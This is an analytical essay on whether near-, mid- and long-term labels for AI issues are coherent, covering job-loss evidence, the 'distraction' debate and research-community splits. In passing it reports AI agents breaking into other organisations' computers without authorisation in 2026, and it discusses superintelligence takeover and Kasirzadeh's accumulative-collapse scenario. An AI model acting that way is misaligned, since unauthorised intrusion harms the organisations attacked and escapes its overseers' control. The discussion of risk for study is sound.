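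The mid-term lasts a few years at most, and may disappear, if the arrival is early, but it lasts decades if the arrival is late. Much of this range comes from disagreement about the arrival date, but the near-term boundary also moves as time passes. Assuming a two-year near-term and an arrival in mid-2029, Baum would have calculated a mid-term of about seven and a half years in December 2019. The same assumptions give a mid-term of only six months in December 2026.

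Baum's definition of near-term AI is awkward for the medium-term AI hypothesis. He expects futurists to care most about the years just before human-level AI, when people can influence it most. But he counts those years as near-term once developers have a clear path to building it. Presentists and futurists would then have common ground without a mid-term category. If human-level AI is 40 years away, there is plenty of time for a mid-term period, but part of that time may interest neither group.

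The Cambridge essay's window is always ten years long, so it does not shrink in this way. Counted from December 2026, it runs from December 2031 to December 2041. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, the whole window falls before it, but if it arrives in mid-2029, someone who studies only that window will miss the years before its arrival.

### Whether the mid-term has already begun

Some AI in use in 2026 arguably meets both of Parson's criteria. AI that programmers use to write software mostly helps existing employees with existing tasks, so it looks near-term on the test of scale. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. A single chatbot may advise many millions of people on their health, finances and relationships, far more than any doctor has ever advised at once, even though each answer resembles something a doctor or a friend might say.

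Possible examples of mid-term AI existed even in 2019. Parson and colleagues wrote that small-scale uses of AI in government decisions "already abound", and saw early signs of larger developments in the targeting of political messages since 2016. In the paper with Lempert, they observed that Uber used algorithms to manage its dealings with drivers, who could see only a small part of how the system worked. A company that matches drivers with passengers across a city controls part of a market, but not all of it, because passengers can still take a bus or use a competitor.

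People still decide whether to build and deploy these systems. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 acted without authorisation, but people stopped them. Most current AI therefore passes the test of substantial human control, and nearly all of it passes that of formal control.

Whether the mid-term has begun depends on what Parson's group mean by effects that are "qualitatively changed". One of their examples is AI that takes power away from current decision-makers, but they don't say how much power it would have to take. The mid-term began before they wrote about it on a generous reading, but on a strict one it won't begin until something closer to Max is in use. Either reading is compatible with their aim of getting more people to study such systems. But an official would have to find out which decision-makers had lost power to a particular system, and decide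 how much loss was enough, before applying the criterion.

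## Whether issues can be sorted into a single category

One system or issue could belong to two or three of the categories at once, even if officials agreed on where every boundary lies. Critics see this overlap as a reason to distrust the labels, while defenders reply that a careful definition removes it. Whether the defenders are right depends on the cause of the overlap, which varies from case to case.

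### What a partition requires

A set of categories is a partition if each item belongs to exactly one of them. The age groups 0–17, 18–64 and 65 or over partition a country's population. "Pupils", "workers" and "pensioners" do not, because a pensioner with a part-time job belongs to two groups and a baby belongs to none. The age groups are all defined by a person's age, while each of the other groups is defined by a different test.

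*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* defines near-term AI as AI with a clear path to being built, and long-term AI as AI with human-level general intelligence. A system can meet just one of these definitions, both or neither.

| | Below human level | At or above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path to building it | Near-term | Near-term and long-term |
| No clear path | Mid-term | Long-term |

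Every system fits at least one category, because anything that fails both the near-term and long-term tests is mid-term by default. But a system that passes both tests is both near-term and long-term, so the categories overlap. Baum attributed what he called "chronological blurring" to using a different dimension for each label. In 2020 the overlap hardly mattered, because few people claimed to have a clear path to human-level AI. If a developer finds one, the overlap will no longer be empty, even under the same definitions.

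A single scale with cut-offs can keep categories from overlapping. If a definition sorts systems by the date people first use them, no system can be both near-term and long-term, because each has only one such date. However, this works only for items that occupy a single point on the scale. Bias in hiring software began years ago and will probably continue for years, so it spans a range of dates. Many issues are like this, so a definition can place every system in one category and still leave issues that belong to more than one.

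### Systems that don't stay in one period

Baum gives the B-52H, an American bomber due to fly through the 2050s, as an example of a present system with a long future. Bombers already use AI to improve their targeting. Baum suggests that if engineers fitted the B-52H with current algorithms, the air force might still be running them in the 2050s. Armed forces have kept old technology for that long before. A 2016 report found that some American nuclear weapon systems still used eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s.

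Baum classes the bomber's software as near-term AI that happens to stay in use for a long time. Sorting by period of use would instead place it in all three categories. With the cut-offs used earlier, December 2031 and December 2041, software in use from the start of 2027 to the end of 2055 would spend 5 years in the near term, 10 in the mid-term and 14 in the long term.

A definition can remove this overlap by specifying the date of first use, which makes the software near-term only. The problems it raises may still change as it ages. The engineers who wrote it can repair it in 2027, but by 2055 most of them will have retired, and hostile states will have had nearly three decades to look for its weaknesses. An official who correctly classifies the bomber as near-term and considers it no further will have no plan for these later problems.

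Human-level AI could cause an overlap in the opposite direction if it arrived early. Baum reviewed several surveys of AI researchers and noted that their earliest estimates might fall within the near term. Giving the capability test precedence, as suggested earlier, would put each issue back in a single category, but an issue classed as "long-term" might then need attention as soon as next year.

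The rule also covers only systems that reach human level. *Bridging the Gap* mentions an argument that AI considerably below that level might be powerful enough to pose catastrophic risks. By Baum's definitions, such a system would be near-term or mid-term, yet it would raise the issue that people most associate with the long term. Labelling a system therefore doesn't settle how to label the issues it raises.

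### Effects that outlast their causes

Prunkl and Whittlestone use a graph to show the difference between a system and its effects. One axis runs from current to very advanced capabilities, and the other from immediate to distant impacts. They place three research groups on it. The AI Now Institute is in the corner for immediate effects of current systems, so the near-term label fits it well. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, works mostly on the distant effects of systems at every level of capability. Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covers a much wider range of the graph. Only one of the three fits a single label, though Prunkl and Whittlestone chose just these three and placed them by judgement.

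The Trust & Technology Initiative worries that the present trends of algorithmic bias, rising technological unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could combine to "lock in much more extreme global inequality". As with the biased hiring software discussed earlier, near-term causes may have a long-term effect.

An effect that lasts from 2026 to 2066 spans all three periods even if the categories refer only to impacts, so specifying whether "long-term" refers to capabilities or impacts does not settle where to place it. There are two obvious rules for choosing a single period, and both have drawbacks.

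One rule is to sort each issue by the period in which its effect begins. This always gives one answer, but it would gradually move most issues into the near-term category, because serious problems often start in a mild form. Loss of control would arguably have moved there in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The other rule is to use the period in which the effect is worst. Loss of control would then stay in the period when forecasters expect its extreme form, but placing any issue would require predicting its peak. For inequality that might grow for decades, that prediction would be little more than a guess.

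### Connected issues and growing issues

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say it is a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as entirely disconnected, as people often do. They argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so those concerned with the long term should pay attention to the short term. People concerned with the short term could also benefit from the long-term community's forecasting and work on contingencies. A campaigner against biased hiring software, for example, might want to know which other decisions employers are likely to hand over to AI in the next few years.

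These are good reasons for the two communities to read each other's work, but not reasons to think that the categories overlap, because two things can affect each other and still be distinct. A person's schooling affects their career, for example, but schools and employers are easy to tell apart. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh can therefore use the labels and argue for the connections without contradicting themselves. Their argument undermines the idea that separate categories mean separate work, but someone could make that mistake even if every issue fit into exactly one category.

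*Bridging the Gap* comes closer to describing an overlap. It calls surveillance, job automation and military uses of AI "nominally near-term" effects, and expects many such effects to become more disruptive as AI becomes more capable. Each of these may be a single issue that grows, rather than two connected ones. Giving its earlier and later stages different labels would not make them separate issues, or mean that people working on the earlier stage have no reason to care about the later one.

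### Research and institutions with several uses

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with accidents in near-term AI. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, said the work was also relevant to long-term AI, and Baum cites it as near-term research that might provide a foundation for making later systems safe. The topic has remained relevant, since the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 resemble the accidents the paper was meant to help prevent, but that doesn't mean methods from 2016 work on the systems of 2026.

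Researchers disagree about how much findings about present AI systems can carry over to advanced AI. *Bridging the Gap* asks whether the failures of present systems are small-scale versions of the difficulties people might face with advanced AI, or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. People who accept the extrapolation will count a paper on those failures as research for several periods, while those who reject it will count the paper as near-term only. They disagree about how AI works, so a definition of "near-term" can't settle the question.

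In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a later example of methods developed for one purpose and then used for another. Researchers concerned with social harms wanted models whose decisions people could interpret. That work evolved into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which people now pursue partly to reduce existential risks. Kasirzadeh adds that researchers must still identify what else ethical frameworks would need to deal with catastrophic risks.

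Some activities serve several periods because they are very general. Baum mentions efforts to get computer scientists and policymakers talking to each other, which can improve discussion of any kind of AI. Baum also mentions ethical principles broad enough to apply to both current and future systems. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly makes ten recommendations, beginning with more research on what AI systems can and cannot do. It says that they "collectively" address short-term and long-term impacts, so some of them may help with only one kind.

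Institutions can also outlast the period in which they were founded, as the United Nations and the IPCC have. *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI policy is still flexible but likely to become more rigid, so early choices, including how to describe the problem, may limit later ones. Suppose a legislature in 2027 gives a regulator the power to inspect AI models before release. If the regulator still has that power when human-level AI arrives, the legislature will have made long-term policy, whether or not it meant to.

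The legislature's decision to create the regulator doesn't fit into a single category, because the legislature makes it once and it has consequences in both 2027 and 2045. It is reasonable, though, to call the regulator's inspections in 2027 near-term and those in 2045 long-term.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh argues that a long-term catastrophe might consist of many near-term harms. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, which she considers the conventional view, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

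Under the decisive hypothesis, a single system causes the damage, reaches nearly every part of society and meets less resistance as it gains resources. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disrupt a particular area, such as the economy or politics, and the disruptions spread and make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

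Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networked household devices, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

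A simple calculation shows why harms that add up are hard to sort into a single category. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 units, and five separate harms each lower that limit by 15. The limit is now 25, so a shock of 30 destroys the society. Preventing any one of the five harms would have left the limit at 40, and the society would have survived. Each harm was therefore necessary for the collapse, although none could have caused it alone. Labelling just one of them "long-term" would be arbitrary, and labelling all five "near-term" would leave the collapse without a category.

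Kasirzadeh therefore thinks it is unsound to treat social and existential risks as separate categories. She cites an interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies AI ethics, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of Gebru's concerns could be part of an existential risk.

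It is much less clear whether the hypothesis is right. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. This supports the claim that disruption can spread worldwide, but not that recovery would be impossible. Most economies and supply chains did recover from the pandemic, and connections between countries can also help recovery by carrying vaccines and food.

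Another objection is that nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh answers that the model's complexity makes it more realistic, and she proposes using monitoring and simulations to look for early warnings. This research programme is sensible, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie. Without knowing them, an official can't tell how far society's tolerance for disruption has fallen.

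The scenario is also only partly near-term. By 2040 its AI systems maintain and improve themselves, so they are more capable than those in use when she wrote, and the final attack is enormous. She also acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. The accumulative hypothesis therefore gives much more reason to expect overlap among harms that weaken whole societies than to put one company's faulty hiring software in the same category as human extinction.

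### Job loss

Different authors have placed job loss in each of the three categories. In 2015, Russell's group treated it as short-term, while Steinhardt treated it as long-term. In 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also listed "wide-scale loss of jobs" as long-term, according to Baum. That same year, Parson's group expected job losses to matter more in the mid-term.

*The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (2019) calls competition between workers and machines the "immediate concern" and control of superintelligence the "longer-term concern", but it concludes that massive job losses are not imminent. The two claims are consistent, because people can worry now about something that is years away. However, a reader who saw only the label "immediate concern" would probably expect the losses to be immediate.

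In a review of evidence on AI and work, the Royal Society says inequality could widen "at least in the short term" if lower-income workers suffer most. It means a transition period, after which things may improve. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) use several labels in one paper, *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. They complain that researchers have neglected AI's "medium and long-term impacts" on society, then suggest that disruption of people's work and economic dignity may be the "greatest immediate risk".

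Employment data can show which of these descriptions fits so far. The best recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence that AI had displaced workers throughout the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025.

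The 19% is a drop relative to less exposed peers, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment among those peers stayed at 100, employment in the exposed group would be 81. If the peers' employment rose from 100 to 110, the exposed group's would be about 89. Employers could produce either result without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer young people as others leave or grow older.

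It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that the decline in the original study remained after the economists controlled for other economic shocks, but that critics immediately challenged the study. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, other researchers have since found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings make it less likely that the original result was a fluke in one company's payroll data. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so if hiring began to fall much earlier, something other than chatbots must explain at least the start of the decline.

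Freelancers may have felt the effects sooner. Hazra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Demirci and others, which found that online advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, and those for creating images fell by 17% after AI image generators arrived. Clients can easily stop commissioning such work, so freelance markets may react faster than payrolls without showing how far payrolls will eventually fall.

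"Job loss" therefore covers several things, and a different label suits each of them.

| Part of the issue | When it happens | AI it requires | Label that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer young people in exposed occupations | Already, if AI is the cause | Current | Near-term |
| Those young people earn less for the rest of their careers | Until the 2060s | Current | Near-term by capability, long-term by duration |
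| Automation eliminates 40% of today's jobs, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario | By 2040 | Probably more capable than today's | Mid-term |
| Machines outperform people at almost any job | Forecasters disagree | At least human-level | Long-term by capability, uncertain by date |

Only the part about hiring is supported by data, while the effect on lifetime earnings is a possibility. Someone who is 23 in 2026 will reach 65 in 2068, so even a temporary fall in hiring could have effects for four decades if a late start permanently lowers people's pay. The last part matches Martin Ford's remark, which Baum quotes, that if machines could match people's ability to think and conceive new ideas, it would be hard to imagine what jobs would remain.

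Writers who disagreed about the label were thus often discussing different parts of the issue. Russell and his co-authors were right that automation would affect jobs before human-level AI arrived. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh have so far been right that wide-scale job loss is further off. But the studies can't show that it will remain distant, because one would expect a gap among young workers both at the start of a much larger change and in a limited change that affects only junior staff.

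### Dividing an issue into parts

Defenders of the labels can handle any overlapping issue as the table does, by splitting it into parts. They can say that "job loss" is several issues, and that each belongs in one category once the definition specifies a dimension. This reply works well when two people use the same phrase for different things, as Russell's group and Steinhardt largely did.

However, the parts may be stages of one process. Suppose the gap spreads from workers under 25 to those under 30, and then to those under 40. The near-term part would become the mid-term part, but nobody could say exactly when. People studying the later stage would also need data from the earlier one, the only stage anyone can observe now. If a ministry gave the two parts to separate teams, each team would need most of what the other had collected.

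Issues can also be divided too finely. Three periods for date and three levels for capability make nine combinations, so a list of 20 issues could become as many as 180 entries. Each entry would fit exactly one category, but readers would need a description such as "lower lifetime pay because of software in use in 2026" to tell the entries apart, and that description would make the category label unnecessary. A defender of the categories should therefore divide an issue only where its parts call for different responses. For example, a government might respond to the fall in junior hiring by paying employers to train graduates, but that would achieve little if machines could do almost any job better than a graduate.

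Some policies can't usefully be divided into near-term and later parts. Hazra and colleagues recommend support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The same scheme might help a junior programmer in 2027 and an accountant in 2037. A legislature can sort recipients by date, but to pass only the near-term part of the law now, it would have to design two schemes where one would have done.

### Giving an issue several labels

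A library book has only one place on the shelf, but the catalogue can list it under several subjects. Researchers could likewise label job loss near-term, mid-term and long-term, and label the B-52H's software with every period in which the air force expects to use it. Using several labels accounts for issues that grow and effects that last, such as those of an institution founded in 2027 that continue into later periods.

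If an issue can belong to more than one category, the categories overlap, so people can't use them for anything that requires each issue to be counted only once. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million and labels six of them near-term, three mid-term and five long-term. The three totals add up to $14 million, although the funder has spent only $10 million. It can still say how much of its money helps with long-term problems. It can't conclude that the rest is available for near-term ones, because at least four of the 14 labels are extra labels on grants it has already counted.

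Multiple labels also become less informative as people use them more generously. If most issues received all three, a researcher looking for neglected long-term topics would get back nearly the whole list. To prevent this, someone would have to decide how closely an issue must be connected with a period to receive its label. A safety paper that might conceivably help with human-level AI probably shouldn't count as long-term, while one that tests a method on increasingly capable systems perhaps should. People would still disagree, but they would be arguing about evidence, which is an improvement.

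A precise definition can remove all overlap between the categories when people sort AI systems, by using a single test or a rule about which test takes precedence. It can remove most of the overlap between issues if people are willing to divide them, though stages that merge will still have vague boundaries. If Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is correct, the risk of collapse will remain spread across harms that each look near-term on their own. A definition can also give research, laws and institutions a single label, for instance by the date of the work or the system it concerns, but people who choose between projects care about what each would achieve. A method that makes both today's software and human-level AI safer is worth funding for both reasons, and a funder that recorded only one of them would undervalue it.

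## Whether the labels harm research and public debate

Critics also worry that the labels harm how people talk to and about one another, which is harder to fix than a badly sorted set of grants. They say the labels cause misunderstandings, slight the people they are applied to, and turn the study of AI into a contest for attention. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true while the others were false.

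### A survey about dates

Prunkl and Whittlestone give the 2016 argument between Oren Etzioni and two critics, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, as an example of a misunderstanding. Etzioni wanted to know what leading researchers thought of Bostrom's warning about superintelligence. As he explained in MIT Technology Review (2016), the main scientific society for AI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when they thought people would achieve it.

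According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) thought it would never arrive. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the 54 respondents who had chosen "more than 25 years", and Bostrom had written that expert surveys put too little probability on late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither Russell nor Bostrom believed in the danger they had been warning about. Dafoe and Russell added that the same results could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think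 superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Etzioni used the survey's answers about when superintelligence would arrive to say whether people should worry about it. Bostrom claims that the result could be catastrophic if people build a machine far more capable than themselves before they know how to make it act as they wish. That can be true whether the machine arrives in 2040 or 2090. When to start preparing depends on both the arrival date and how long preparation takes. If preparation takes 30 years, the answer "more than 25 years" covers both a machine 40 years away, for which people can wait a decade to start, and one 26 years away, for which they are already four years late.

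Ng doubts that anyone can work productively on machines that are so far off. That would have been a better argument for Etzioni, but his survey didn't cover it.

FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom then directed, reported that Etzioni wrote a constructive response and an apology, and that the magazine's editors added both to the end of Dafoe and Russell's article. The experts therefore cleared up much of the misunderstanding within about six weeks, though not for readers who saw only Etzioni's original article.

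Etzioni's question didn't use the term "long-term", so the episode is only suggestive evidence against the labels. But a reader who knows only that superintelligence is a "long-term" issue has learned little except that it isn't expected soon, and could just as easily conclude that it isn't a threat.

Time words can also hide what people disagree about. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial also contrasted existential risks with "actual risks". Its editors seem to have doubted that the existential danger was real, since few people who expected extinction within their lifetimes would ignore it just because it wasn't imminent. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive early would answer the headline's point about timing but wouldn't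 address that doubt.

### What the labels imply about people

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object that "near-term" can suggest short-sightedness and "long-term" can suggest foresight. A researcher who has spent ten years exposing discriminatory software may reasonably dislike having that work called "near-term", especially when colleagues' work is called "long-term".

*Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of AI guidelines, shows how easily a label can imply a judgement. It sorts documents by whether they deal mainly with current problems, such as algorithmic discrimination and privacy, or with problems of future systems, such as superintelligence. It calls the first group "short-termism" and the second "long-termism". The review's definitions favour neither subject, but a guideline against biased hiring software still gets a label that ordinarily means neglecting the future, a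 fault usually attributed to politicians and company directors. Longtermism, by contrast, is the name of a moral philosophy.

The labels can also make long-term work seem less important. The same review describes long-term risks as "hypothetical or, at best, uncertain". To someone with a budget to spend this year, "near-term" may suggest practical and urgent work, while "long-term" may suggest something that can wait. This is one reason Häggström has become less keen on making the longtermist case in public.

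How many researchers find the labels offensive is unknown, but some clearly don't. AlgorithmWatch, for example, campaigns mostly on present harms and uses "short-term" for risks that it takes seriously. A label probably offends more when it is applied to a person than to an issue. Calling a researcher "a near-term person" can sound like a remark about her judgement, whereas calling bias in hiring "a near-term issue" only describes the bias. People could also still insult each other without the time labels. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

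### The charge of distraction

The most serious accusation is that talk of long-term AI takes attention from people whom AI is harming now. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that institutions have limited attention as well as limited money, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a subject that prominent people take up can crowd out others. It argues that the first concern should be suffering "of the sort that we know is possible", for example from facial recognition used to track people and limit their freedoms. It adds that researchers who work on such problems can also reduce existential risk, without making it a global priority.

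In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to the reasoning behind these narratives as well as to their effects. It criticises weighing the future in a way that makes present improvements, such as building a hospital, count for less. It also accuses leading proponents of AI of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a course people can't alter. Its examples include a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company knows how to build AGI. If AGI is bound to come, people only need to ask how to prepare for it, not whether a company should be building it.

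These critics are criticizing a subject and how people argue about it, and they would presumably object just as much if everyone called it "advanced AI". Their criticism counts against the time labels only if the labels make the competition worse, for instance by making two sets of problems look like rivals.

Swoboda and colleagues break down the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from present harms into several steps, each of which could fail. In one version, the discussion distracts by increasing hype and investment in AI. They reply that ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk, in which case the worry didn't cause the investment. Even if it did, more investment need not mean less concern about harm. They take more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from current harms when they resist regulation and recommend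 self-regulation. But they note that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand.

Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, replied to the charge in a 2018 blog post by considering whether the two kinds of work compete for funding, talent and media attention. She argued that donors who paid for research on advanced AI were particularly interested in that subject and would be unlikely to fund work on present problems instead. She also argued that the field was too small to take much talent from other fields, and that the two kinds of work attracted people with different motives. She largely conceded the point about media attention. She thought coverage of superintelligence had been so alarmist that she would have been happy for journalists to drop the subject and write about existing systems.

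Her point about size is weaker now that safety is no longer a tiny speciality. A count of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, described below, found almost as many on safety as on ethics. The argument from motives has held up better, since a lawyer who wants to end discrimination in hiring is unlikely to switch to proving theorems about superintelligence just because that field has grown.

### Headlines and individual worries

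The best evidence about distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all from the United States except 1,500 from Britain. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

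Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If existential headlines distract people from immediate risks, those who read them should rate these risks lower than the control group does.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
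|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The figures are the estimated effects of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their results for the number of tests, because three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true. After that adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is consistent with the distraction charge, but it narrowly missed the threshold, and the estimate in the larger Study 3 was slightly positive. Throughout, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

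This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could rate both problems as serious without choosing between them, while a minister may have money to address only one. Participants also gave their ratings in a single survey, so the study didn't measure the effect of years of alarming newspaper stories. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems.

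*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, treated the finding as close to definitive. One commenter replied that the finding covers only one direction. It concerns the effect of headlines about existential risk, so it can't rule out that reading about bias makes people less worried about extinction.

An earlier and much smaller survey had similar results to Hoes and Gilardi's. *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, a summary of a course project, describes asking 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. Those who thought about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they were somewhat more supportive of policies against it. The correlation between the two concerns was 0.28. With a sample of 82, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from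 about 0.07 to 0.47, so the survey is better evidence that the concerns are related than of how strongly.

### Money and laws

Attention matters most where people have to divide it, as in a budget or a legislature. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

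Existential risk suddenly became a public topic in 2023, and events that year provide a rough test. In August the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The foundation also raised its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another organisation concerned with present harms. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

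The criticism applies better to the AI Safety Summit, held in Britain the following month. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that existing international and national processes were the best place to address harms such as bias. This division of work is reasonable if those processes are effective, but it would not have reassured campaigners who had waited years for them to act.

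This evidence does not show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations plan grants months ahead, and ChatGPT had made every AI issue more prominent, so money for work on bias could have risen despite some distraction. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe the strongest form of the charge, that work on present harms lost its funding and those harms disappeared from policy, for that year.

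Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, once accepted the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he distinguishes the opinions of individuals from the coalitions that lobby for policies, and says he thinks the evidence doesn't support the argument in either case. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since the 2023 order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. The essay itself makes the opposite complaint, that hostility in Washington to AI "ethics" has made it harder to get attention for existential risk.

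### Who writes with whom

The labels might have harmed research even without shifting any funding, if the two coalitions are unwilling to cooperate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the communities are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609). They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

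Roytburg and Miller then calculated homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. If ten pairs of researchers have written papers together, and both people work in the same field in eight of those pairs, homophily is 80%. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they found homophily of 83.1%. They interpret this to mean that more than four in five collaborations take place between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

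That reading is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of those 4,564 authors were mixed. If half of the core researchers have used the vocabulary of both fields, the communities are less separate than the headline figure suggests.

The method also creates some of the agreement it measures. An author's label comes from the author's papers, so two people who have written only with each other must receive the same label, and the link between them counts as homophily. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels and found homophily well above chance. But shuffling also removes this built-in agreement, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% is due to the labeling method.

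The gap between safety and ethics researchers is real but modest. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. The connections between the fields have also been presented as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This is a weaker sign of distance, since the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore reflects AI publishing generally, where a few people have a great many co-authors.

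Even a perfect measurement of the separation between near-term and long-term researchers would need a comparison with other specialties. Researchers mostly co-author papers with people who study the same thing, so specialists in translation and in computer vision might be just as separate, even though they aren't considered divided into opposing camps.

### Who answers whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. This gives evidence of whether researchers read and answer one another, which co-authorship can't show. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the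 other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They used the scores to sort the papers into four groups, leaving out 19 whose full text was unavailable.

| | Combines the fields' concerns little | Combines them substantially |
|---|---|---|
| Engages little with the other field | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| Engages directly with it | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

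Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on the circuits inside a language model counts as disengaged if it never mentions fairness, whether its authors are hostile to AI ethics or had no reason to bring it up. Ordinary specialisation probably explains most of the disengagement.

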